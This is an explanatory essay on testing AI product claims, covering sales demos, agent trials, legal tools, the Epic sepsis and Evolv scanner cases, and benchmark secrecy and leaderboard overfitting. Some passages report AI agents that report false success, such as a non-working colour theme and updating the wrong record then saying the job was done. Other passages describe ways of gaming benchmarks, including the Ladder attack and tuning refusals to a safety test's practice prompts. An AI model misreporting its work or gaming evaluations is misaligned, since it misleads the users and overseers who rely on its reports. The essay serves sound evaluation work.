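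Over two years, agents became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall, a measure that also covers how well they cope with disruption and judge their own chances of success. Reliability improved moderately on the customer service tasks and barely on the assistant tasks. Most models coped well with technical faults, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. A seller who has rehearsed a demo with the phrase "cancel my subscription" may not know what the agent will do when a customer types "end my plan". The study's trend lines are rough because it used only two benchmarks, and just 26 customer service tasks remained after the researchers dropped those with errors.

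Newer models are still unreliable on some kinds of tasks, though they are reliable on others. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 agents three attempts at each of its data analysis tasks. On one group of tasks, the best agent got all three attempts right on 11% of the tasks, and 11 of the 13 agents did so on none. On another group, GPT-6 Astra succeeded all three times on every task it solved at least once.

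### Why the buyer is at a disadvantage

In a sales demo, the seller knows which inputs work, has practised the wording and decides when to stop. The buyer usually sees one run. The table compares a good system, which succeeds 95% of the time, with a poor one, which succeeds 50% of the time, assuming independent runs.

| What the buyer sees | Good system passes | Poor system passes | Likelihood ratio |
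|---|---|---|---|
| The best of five recorded takes | Almost 100% | 96.9% | 1.03 |
| One live run | 95% | 50% | 1.9 |
| At least eight successes in ten live runs | 98.8% | 5.5% | 18 |
| Ten successes in ten live runs | 59.9% | 0.1% | 613 |

The recorded demo is almost worthless as evidence. Requiring ten successes out of ten gives the strongest evidence, but it would reject the good system four times in ten, so most buyers would do better to require eight.

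Buyers also have to recognise failures, which can take an expert. Devin once built Answer.AI a web page with what looked like a working colour theme. The team discovered that the theme did nothing, and that the page was displaying the defaults, only when someone tried to change the colours. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended cleanly, after actions that looked valid. Some agents updated the wrong record and then reported that the job was done. Buyers watching such a run would see a confirmation message and probably believe it.

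By the time the errors appear, the buyer has signed the contract, connected the product to its systems and trained its staff. The seller has been paid, and the salesperson has usually moved on to another customer.

### What to ask for instead

The obvious remedy is to run the product live on the buyer's own cases. The buyer should draw these at random from past work, without removing the awkward ones. Before the first run, the buyer should write down what counts as success, the number of runs and the passing score. Every run should then count, even if it crashes or the seller wants to restart it. The buyer's own staff should judge the outcome from the records afterwards, because the agent's final message is poor evidence of what it did.

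A buyer learns more from many different cases than from many repeats of a few. In Li and colleagues' 10,140 runs of Claude Opus 5, the standard error of its average was 1.9 percentage points, which is what about 600 independent runs would give. If all the runs had been independent, it would have been about 0.5. Repeats are still useful for checking whether a success was luck. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends separating variation between tasks from variation between runs of the same task. A buyer with time for 60 runs might try 20 cases three times each, rewording the request each time.

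A trial of that size can expose a bad product, but it is too small to confirm that a product is excellent. If a product handles 20 different cases without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 cases without a failure. To detect rarer failures, the buyer has to start with a limited rollout and keep counting errors. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to real work, and that they set higher levels when no person reviews its output.

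Detecting hidden workers requires a different check, since Nate's investors could have placed orders all day without noticing any. The buyer can ask for logs of every step, the share of jobs that a person touched, and a written statement that the logs are complete. It can also send several hundred jobs at once, at an unannounced hour. A call centre will slow down far more than software under such a load. The buyer can value promised features at nothing until they arrive, or make part of the payment depend on their delivery.

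Sellers can fairly object that a product may need days of configuration before it can handle an unfamiliar system, and that a trial without it may understate what the product can do. Devin might have done better at Answer.AI if someone from Cognition had set it up for nbdev. The buyer and seller can agree on a setup period, using practice cases that don't count, and then leave the product unchanged during the trial.

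### Do trials change decisions?

The evidence on such trials is thin and consists mainly of anecdotes from people who like writing about their tools. Nobody seems to have compared companies that ran trials with similar companies that bought after a demo. Because of its result, Answer.AI stayed with tools that its programmers could steer. One programmer there had spent several hours on Devin's attempts at a feature, then wrote it alone in about 90 minutes.

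Liquid AI subscribed to Devin on the first day and tested it afterwards. Its engineer called the results disappointing but was still using the product four months later. tuliren (2025) compares it to having three to five interns per engineer, but complains that it fails as soon as a task gets slightly complicated. tuliren also reports paying $500 a month to use it on personal projects.

The engineer's decision may be rational, because the product's value also depends on how much time each success saves and each failure wastes. Suppose a success saves four hours of work. If the user can spot and discard a failure in half an hour, the product saves time overall when it succeeds more than 11% of the time. If each failure wastes three hours, as some of Answer.AI's did, it has to succeed more than 43% of the time. A buyer can work out which case applies before signing by counting and timing the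 failures.

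## What independent tests found about products already on sale

Few buyers can run a trial large enough to check a claim such as "98% accurate". Universities, hospitals and government agencies sometimes have results from larger tests, and some of these sharply contradict the advertising. At least one recent test broadly confirmed the vendor's figures, though most of that product's alarms were still false.

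### "Hallucination-free" legal research

Courts have reprimanded lawyers for citing cases a chatbot made up. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate legal research in the United States, sell AI tools that are meant to prevent such hallucinations. The tools search a legal database and have a language model write an answer from what they find. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said the method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

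In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 questions to three of these tools in spring 2024. They registered the questions in advance, so they couldn't pick only those the tools got wrong. Most were research questions of the kind lawyers ask, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers marked the answers by hand. Another marker, who hadn't seen the first marks, agreed with 85% of them in a sample of 48.

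An answer counted as a hallucination if it included a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no sources for its main points.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinations among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
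| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database, so the search step helped. But the advertised claims were true only in a narrow sense. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it linked to a real case that another judge had decided. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to read the case to notice them.

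Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study had tested the wrong product. In its *AI on Trial*, the company explains that Ask Practical Law AI searches only its practical guides and should decline questions that they don't cover. That is a fair defence of the 62%. However, the company had refused the researchers access to Westlaw's tool three times. After objecting, it made that tool available and called it "the right tool for this work", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). When tested, Westlaw's tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

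Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests, based on how customers use the Westlaw tool, showed about 90% accuracy (Artificial Lawyer, *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study*, 2024). The study's strict marking explains part of the gap, but counting every incomplete answer as accurate would have raised the tool's score to only 67%. The tools did best on questions with false premises and worse on questions that resemble lawyers' real work, so trick questions don't explain the rest. Customers may ask easier questions than the researchers did, but outsiders could check this only with the company's test data.

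### The 98% text detector

Workado sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. The company claimed over 98% accuracy "across all types of text" from programs like ChatGPT, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). In April 2025, the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, alleged that independent testing had found just 53% accuracy on general-purpose content.

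Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* (2025) quotes the FTC's explanation that the underlying model was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles, and that Workado had neither built it nor tested it on the marketing copy and other plain text its customers usually submitted. The 98% figure may have been roughly right for academic writing. Workado settled the case, and the FTC's final order bars it from advertising the detector's accuracy without reliable evidence.

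The 53% figure is also ambiguous. The FTC's announcement calls it the accuracy rate, but Truth in Advertising describes it as the share of AI-written texts that the detector caught. A detector that catches 53% of AI-written essays could be useful to a teacher if it almost never flags an honest student's work, but if it also flags half of the honest essays, it is no better than a coin toss. A buyer of any detector therefore needs to know how often it misses what it should catch, how often it raises a false alarm, and how common the thing it detects is.

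### A sepsis alarm that performed as claimed

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. In 2018 Epic, which makes hospital record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Such models are usually judged by their AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside results for Epic's first model varied widely, from 0.47 to 0.83.

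One likely reason is that the first model used antibiotic orders as a warning sign. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alarm based on the order comes too late to help much.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 and reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The new version performed better than the old one at every site. Wong had led a critical outside test of the first version in 2021, so leniency is unlikely to explain the favourable result.

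The confirmation has limits. Epic gave the researchers its figures in a video call, so they were not quite an advertising claim. Each health system had first tuned the model on its own patients. The study also followed Epic's advice to leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, which removed 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases. The alarms were live, so they may have prompted the tests and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis. Recorded sepsis rates didn't change after the health systems began using the model, which makes a large distortion less likely.

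Despite these good scores, most alarms were false. For this comparison, the researchers set the alarm at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | AUROC | Visits with sepsis | False alarms among visits without sepsis | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 12% | 26% |
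| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 4% | 20% |

The reason is the base rate, meaning how common sepsis is among the patients. If a share $p$ of visits involve sepsis, the alarm catches a share $s$ of them, and it also goes off for a share $f$ of the other visits, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

At MetroHealth's rates, 10,000 visits include 180 with sepsis, and the alarm catches 108 of them. It also goes off in 4% of the other 9,820 visits, or about 393. So only 108 of 501 alarms are right, about 22%. (The study's figure is 20% because the rates in the table are rounded.)

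The alarm is still right on 9,535 of the 10,000 visits, so a salesperson could truthfully call it 95% accurate, but an alarm that never went off would be 98% accurate. The base rate also explains why MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a smaller share of correct alarms than Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful. At MetroHealth, a patient's probability of sepsis is 1.8% before an alert and about 22% after one, which may well justify a nurse's visit. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so the alerts add up. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. Staff who get that many may start to ignore them.

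### An "independent" report with 14 drafts

Evolv sells scanners that use AI to detect weapons as people walk through without emptying their pockets. Its chief executive said the system had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives". In 2022, the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, published a test that gave the scanner 2.84 out of 3. Evolv promoted the result as validation by a "fully independent third party".

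The security research firm IPVM obtained a private version of the report through a freedom of information request. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* reported that this version gave the scanner 1.3 out of 3 for detecting large knives, which it missed in 42% of 24 walkthroughs. With so few attempts, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 60%, but no rate in that range is consistent with the chief executive's claim. Evolv didn't dispute the private report's conclusions.

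Averaging hid the scanner's weakness at detecting knives. The public report combined eight kinds of weapon detection into one score of 2.7, so the seven kinds other than knives must have averaged 2.9. The report also gave the scanner full marks for showing a red icon on a tablet when the tablet lost its connection. According to IPVM, the overall score gave knives no more weight than that icon.

IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* uses more than 1,000 pages of documents to show how the test came about. Evolv paid for the test, about $20,000 according to two sources, and drafted scoring criteria for it. An NCS4 director encouraged the company to add features it often showed in demos. The report then went through at least 14 drafts, in which Evolv staff used tracked changes to delete poor results and the evaluators' advice to be fully open with customers.

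NCS4 replied that it had used tracked changes only to collect feedback and hadn't altered individual ratings. The documents partly support this. The day before publication, Evolv's marketing chief asked whether NCS4 could delete a score of 2.3 for the audible alarm, and NCS4 left it in. But a company doesn't need to change a rating if it can keep it out of the public version. NCS4 also said that its reports are "not research output or a validation of capabilities", which contradicts Evolv's advertising.

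Evolv argued in its defence that publishing a scanner's weaknesses would help attackers, and that potential customers could read the private report if they signed a confidentiality agreement. This is a reasonable argument for withholding which types of knife get through, but a poor one for publishing a flattering average without warning that the scanner often misses knives. The BBC gave that warning without naming the types.

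In October 2022, a student brought a seven-inch knife through an Evolv scanner at school and stabbed another student. The FTC says officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, which led to a false alarm rate of 50%. The agency sued Evolv in November 2024. According to Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, one of the complaint's two counts concerned the NCS4 report. The FTC alleged that Evolv had not disclosed that it had helped design the test, had worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings, and had sponsored lunches at NCS4's conferences.

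Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), forbids misleading claims about tests as well as about the scanner. It also let some schools cancel their contracts, but not those that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying, presumably because they had had a chance to see the scanner's faults.

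When police tested Evolv's scanners in New York's subway, 2,749 scans produced 118 false alarms and found 12 knives but no guns, CBS News reports. If each knife set off one alarm, about 9% of the alarms were correct. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* notes that the police didn't disclose how many officers the scanners needed or how many riders refused a search. The figures also don't show how many weapons the scanners missed. Evolv has continued to gain customers, adding 70 in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026).

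### Tests that vendors can leave

A vendor can also use a test it had no part in to promote its product. Lerner reports that LexisNexis told Law360 Pulse that the Stanford-led researchers hadn't contacted it beforehand and that its own research had found fewer hallucinations. But LexisNexis also published *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, which advertised that its tool was accurate more than three times as often as Thomson Reuters' product. That product was Ask Practical Law AI, which Thomson Reuters says it never meant for such questions. In the same post, LexisNexis said it was promising hallucination-free links, "not perfection".

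LexisNexis had more control over its part in a study published in February 2025 by Vals AI, a firm that tests language models. The study compared legal AI tools with lawyers on seven tasks, such as summarising documents. Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores* reports that vendors had to agree to take part and provide technical support. Vals AI evaluated Lexis+ AI, but LexisNexis withdrew it, and the published report covers the four other tools.

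LexisNexis explained that a major upgrade had made the results out of date, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). That is plausible, since these products change every few months. But LexisNexis didn't enter its upgraded product in another Vals AI study that October, on legal research. Thomson Reuters didn't take part either, and vLex, another large vendor, withdrew before publication. According to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), vLex said the study wasn't designed for enterprise tools, while the other two gave no reason. The October study's finding that AI did better than lawyers therefore doesn't cover the research tools that most lawyers are likely to encounter.

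If vendors can withdraw after seeing a bad result, the published scores make the market look better than it is. Selective publication could have the same effect on New York's hiring audits. Readers are better off treating a withdrawal as a bad sign, though a vendor with a good product may also withdraw because of the timing of a release. Vals AI at least disclosed that LexisNexis had withdrawn.

The vendors that stay can then advertise their rank. Thomson Reuters' *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* reports that its CoCounsel tool had the highest average score, 79.5%, "among all participating vendors". That average covers four of the seven tasks, so the comparison is fair only if the rivals' averages cover the same four.

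### How often do claims fail?

Nobody can estimate from these cases how often vendors' claims are false. The FTC brings a case when it believes a company has broken the law, and IPVM asked for the Evolv documents after years of doubts about the scanner. Journalists also rarely report that a product works as described. Suppose outsiders test 100 products and 20 fall well short of their claims. If the press covers 80% of the failures and 10% of the successes, readers will see 16 failures and 8 successes, so two-thirds of the stories will be about failures even though only a fifth of the products failed.

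The legal research study is better evidence than the others, because the researchers chose leading products and fixed their questions before they knew the results. All three tools fell short of their marketing. But the tools came from only two companies in one industry, and LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test. The sepsis model improved greatly between versions, so a failure in an older version is weak evidence about the product now on sale.

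The way these claims went wrong probably applies to other products more than the failure rate does. Workado's figure may have held for academic abstracts, LexisNexis's promise covered only links, and Evolv's score was an average that included status icons. In each case, customers could easily mistake a narrow result for a promise about the whole product. A buyer can guard against this by asking which cases the vendor tested, what counted as a success, and how often the product made each kind of mistake.

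Even a confirmed claim may not hold for a new buyer. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set Epic's alarm to go off at a score of 14, while Emory could set it at 37. A hospital that copied Emory's setting could miss many patients whom Michigan's would catch. The model had just passed the largest outside test so far, but Wong and colleagues still recommend that each hospital test it on its own patients.

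## Hidden, fresh and limited-access tests

Evolv helped draft the criteria for the test that it later advertised, so it knew in advance what its scanner would face. Evaluators can prevent this by keeping the questions secret, replacing them regularly, or limiting how often a developer may take the test. Each measure blocks some kinds of gaming and leaves others open:

| Measure | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
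|---|---|---|
| Secret questions | Training on the answers or looking them up | Practising on similar questions, or retaking the test until luck helps |
| New questions | Profiting from leaks of old ones | Practising on similar questions, or exploiting a weak grader |
| Few attempts | Using scores as feedback, or publishing the luckiest of many tries | Training on leaked questions |

The American standards agency NIST has long tested face recognition on secret photographs. Vendors send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers, so the photographs never leave the agency. Companies with leading language models rarely hand them over, so evaluators usually have to send their questions to the company's servers, which makes the questions much harder to keep secret.

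### How feedback turns noise into a score

If a model's true success rate is $p$, its score on a test with $n$ questions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 500 questions and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so a model with a true success rate of 50% will usually score between 46% and 54%. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites a warning that the standard formulas for this error can mislead when a benchmark has only a few hundred questions.

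A developer who sees a score after every submission can fit the noise in those scores without knowing a single answer. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a test with yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits many lists of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes their majority answer to each question. Each kept list has slightly more right answers than wrong ones, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 500 questions, 200 random lists should yield a combined list that scores about 64%, and 1,000 lists should yield one that scores about 79%. The best single list of the 200 would score only about 56%. All of these lists, including the combined ones, would score around 50% on new questions.

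Developers game a test in a milder way whenever they keep the changes that raised their score and drop the rest. Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, guards against this by using one part of its test data for public scores during the contest and a private part to decide the winner. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a physics contest in which the team leading the public leaderboard had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, then finished eighth on the private data.

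### The Ladder

Kaggle's private data protects the final ranking, but the public leaderboard can still mislead people until the contest ends. Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, protects the public leaderboard by giving developers less feedback:

1. The organisers choose a margin, such as 2 percentage points.
2. When a submission arrives, the program calculates its score without showing it.
3. If the score beats the displayed best by more than the margin, the program displays it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
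4. Otherwise, the program displays the old best again.

An invented run with a margin of 2 points might look like this:

| Submission | Actual score | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.3% | 62% |
| 2 | 62.9% | 62% |
| 3 | 64.6% | 64% |
| 4 | 65.8% | 64% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 64% |
| 6 | 66.9% | 66% |

The developer can't tell that submission 4 was slightly better than submission 3, or that submission 5 was much worse. The displayed score can also rise only about 50 times, however many submissions the developer makes, so the developer gets little feedback to exploit.

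For $k$ submissions and $n$ questions, Blum and Hardt prove how fast the worst error can grow, leaving out constant factors:

$$\text{ordinary leaderboard: at least } \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}, \qquad \text{Ladder: at most } \left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Increasing the number of submissions from 100 to 10,000 makes the ordinary leaderboard's bound ten times as large, but raises the Ladder's by only about 13% on a 500-question test.

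In a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden answers, the ordinary leaderboard's scores became badly inflated, while the Ladder's stayed within the range expected from chance. Blum and Hardt also reran a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 submissions, using a version of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically, at one standard error of the difference between a new submission and the previous best. The rankings barely changed, so the Ladder did little harm to honest contestants, but this contest had little overfitting to prevent.

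The guarantee is almost useless at the size of many AI benchmarks, because with 500 questions $n^{-1/3}$ alone is 13 percentage points. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the sample is small. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) adds randomness to the algorithm and reduces the error to about $n^{-0.4}$, which is still 8 points for 500 questions.

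Developers can also get more feedback by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Meta entered 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena under different names, which would count as 27 accounts unless the organisers knew they came from one company.

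### When ranks survive a new test

The rebuilt ImageNet test is the best-known evidence that rankings can survive years of reuse. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) repeated the original process of collecting and labelling photographs to build new tests for ImageNet and a smaller benchmark, CIFAR-10. Better models tended to lose less accuracy on the new tests. If researchers had been fitting the old tests, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. Each point of accuracy gained on the old test came with 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

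Recht and colleagues think scores fell because the new photographs were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest candidate photographs, models scored almost the same as on the original ImageNet test. The models' ranking was less stable near the top, where scores were close. The model that ranked first on the old test came third on the new one, and the model that had ranked fourth came first.

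*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions. The scores agreed closely, and overfitting typically changed accuracy by less than 1 point, even among the best submissions. Most of the exceptions had very small test sets, or public and private parts that the organisers had not split at random. People often cite the study as evidence that ranks are more stable than scores, but it did not measure that.

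The study deliberately left out changes in rank. When hundreds of contestants have nearly the same score, small random differences can reorder them even if nobody has overfitted. So on Kaggle, scores may well have been more stable than ranks. A ranking is most stable when the new questions are harder for everyone and the models' scores are far apart.

Roelofs and colleagues also question whether limiting attempts makes results more reliable. They have good evidence for this doubt on Kaggle, where contestants know that private data will decide the prize and gain nothing lasting from an inflated public score. A company that advertises its public score has more to gain from inflating it.

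### Language models and agents

Recent evidence is mixed on whether rewording test questions changes how language models rank. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded the questions in six benchmarks and found that scores fell but rankings stayed largely the same. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) replaced words in MMLU questions and got almost the same ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The ranking was less stable on SQuAD, a reading test, where GPT-4.1 Nano dropped from 8th to 12th when words changed and GPT-OSS-120b rose from 14th to 9th when sentence structure changed.

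Rankings can differ much more between two tests of the same skill than between two wordings of the same test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared models on GSM8K and MathQA, which both test mathematics. The rankings disagreed at first but became much more similar after every model had practised each type of task. Some of the original disagreement therefore arose because some models were more familiar with a type of question, an advantage that keeping the particular questions secret wouldn't remove.

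Rankings of AI agents can also depend on the harness each model runs in. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed about 30,000 runs on 22 benchmarks. They estimated the reliability of rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a ranking reflects only lasting differences. Rankings of model-harness pairs scored 0.94 to 0.99, but rankings of the models themselves scored only 0.15 to 0.84, because a different harness can favour a different model.

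Adding similar tasks, even an unlimited number, would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.1 if the evaluators kept the same few harnesses. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. These figures are projections from a statistical model, but they suggest that a buyer who will use a particular harness can trust an agent leaderboard more than someone who wants to know which model is best in general.

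Agents at the top of an old benchmark may also be too similar to rank. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of July 2026. The top two entries each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. All of the top ten solved the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51, leaving only 164 that could distinguish between them. No two adjacent entries in the top thirty differed by a statistically significant amount.

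The top thirty spanned 8.8 percentage points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone varied by 29.8 points across nine harnesses. On a larger SWE-bench test, with 2,294 tasks and a much wider range of agents, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs did differ significantly. Separating agents this similar would be just as hard on a secret test with 500 tasks, because secrecy doesn't reduce random error.

### ARC's hidden puzzles

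The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, has probably published more than anyone about how its hidden tests work. In ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the interactive ARC-AGI-3, the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples made of coloured grids. Developers may use the public tasks however they like, but official scores come from two hidden sets of 120 tasks each.

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) reports that models can be tested on the more secret set only on offline machines, with 12 hours of computing on at most four graphics chips. This protects the tasks but excludes the leading commercial models, which run on their developers' servers. ARC Prize tests those models on the other, "semi-private" set, and the developers agree not to retain the data. It also switches off web search, which could leak tasks. ARC Prize acknowledges that some tasks may leak anyway, so it releases a new version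 of the benchmark roughly once a year.

Hidden tasks reveal tuning to public ones. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC-AGI benchmarks, found drops of 10% to 20% from public to hidden tasks. Only 13 of the 66 papers reported both scores, so the typical drop may be larger. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports a smaller drop for a solver tuned on the public tasks, from 76.1% on those tasks to 72.9% on the semi-private set.

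ARC Prize now accepts a new ARC-AGI-2 score from an outside developer only if the public and semi-private results are within 3 points. This seems too strict. At a success rate of 75%, the standard error is about 4 points for a score on 120 tasks and about 5.6 points for the difference between two such scores. If both sets were random draws from the same pool, an honest developer's results would fall outside the 3-point limit more than half the time. Matching the sets for difficulty reduces this variation, but ARC Prize doesn't say by how much.

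The solver's makers took their small gap as a sign of limited overfitting, which is reasonable for a system that had never been exposed to the hidden tasks. But a gap that narrows over the years can mean that the hidden tasks have leaked and developers are now overfitting both sets, so ARC Prize watches for this.

Developers can also get round a hidden test by training a model on generated problems, if the hidden tasks resemble the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's report on its newest benchmark, describes a loop in which a model writes and solves puzzles, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, the model has trained on puzzles similar to every hidden task.

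The foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, deliberately or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code in its reasoning, such as treating 3 as green, although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. This shows that the model had learned ARC's format, which is public, but it doesn't show how much that raised its score.

The proposed remedy is to make hidden tasks deliberately different from the public ones, which makes public scores a poor guide to performance on the hidden tasks. In August 2026, *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reported that an agent using GPT-5.6 had won all 183 levels of the 25 public games. A cheaper Gemini model scored 96.4 after learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. In ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The comparison doesn't measure overfitting,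 because it mixes the effects of a better harness and practice on the games, but a score of 100% on the public games doesn't show skill at unfamiliar ones.

Harnesses can overfit too. Noqta, a technology blog, reports that in ARC Prize's testing, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another when using a harness built for particular public games.

The same problem could affect safety tests. MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes practice prompts for its AILuminate safety benchmark and keeps the prompts used for official grades secret. If the two sets are similar, a developer can raise a model's grade by training it to refuse requests in the style of the practice set. That training would be useful if real users made dangerous requests in the same style, but the grade would be weak evidence of how the model handles requests in other styles.

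### Keeping questions fresh

Replacing questions limits the damage from leaks, because a leaked question is useful only until it is removed from the test. LiveCodeBench does this with dated programming problems. LiveBench, a broader benchmark, adds new tasks every month and publishes questions after using them. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) credits LiveBench with slowing leakage but points out that it depends on one team's willingness to keep updating it. New questions also make scores harder to compare over time. If July's questions are harder than June's, a better model can get a lower score, so evaluators have to retest the old models or adjust for difficulty.

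Some benchmark designers choose new questions because current models fail them, which keeps a test hard but can bias it. Wohnig and colleagues cite Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers kept only questions that five chosen models got wrong. Those five start at a disadvantage against any model that makes different mistakes, even one that is no better overall. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a proof that progress on benchmarks renewed in this way can stall after a few rounds.

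### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes. Researchers could document the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because the tasks were public. Users of a secret test have to trust its curator to find such errors. Secrecy also doesn't fix a weak grader. The Berkeley program that got full marks without attempting any tasks would do just as well on secret tasks with the same flaws.

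The curator also gains power because it alone decides what counts as a good answer. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) worry especially about companies that sell training data to AI developers and also rank their models. Scale AI, for example, runs private leaderboards and has listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers. Even if such a company never leaks a question, the people who write its training data may prefer answers in their own style when judging.

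Bansal and Maini simulated this with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of human experts. Each model answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a separate copy of the same small model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two copies on 805 new prompts. GPT-4o chose the copy trained on its own answers 51% of the time, while Claude chose that copy 39% of the time, so the choice of judge changed which copy won.

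This is weak evidence about people, because language models are known to favour their own writing and human experts may do so less. But it shows how a hidden test could be biased without anyone cheating. A curator can reduce the risk by having some people write the training data and others do the grading, but outsiders can't confirm that from a list of scores.

### Records that outsiders can check

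Wohnig and colleagues propose that the curator of a hidden test publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions and answers before testing begins. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the text, but it would no longer match if the curator changed a question afterwards. The curator would later disclose a random sample of the questions so outsiders can check their quality and look for signs that the test had already leaked. The fingerprint can't show that the questions were good or that nobody saw them early.

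Publishing a pass or fail for every task helps too. Liu and colleagues could examine 254 SWE-bench submissions without running any models because the benchmark's maintainers publish these results. A secret test could do the same with anonymous task numbers, and readers could then work out whether a lead was larger than chance would explain. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* notes that ARC Prize publishes results for each of that benchmark's 25 public games, but only overall scores for the 110 hidden ones.

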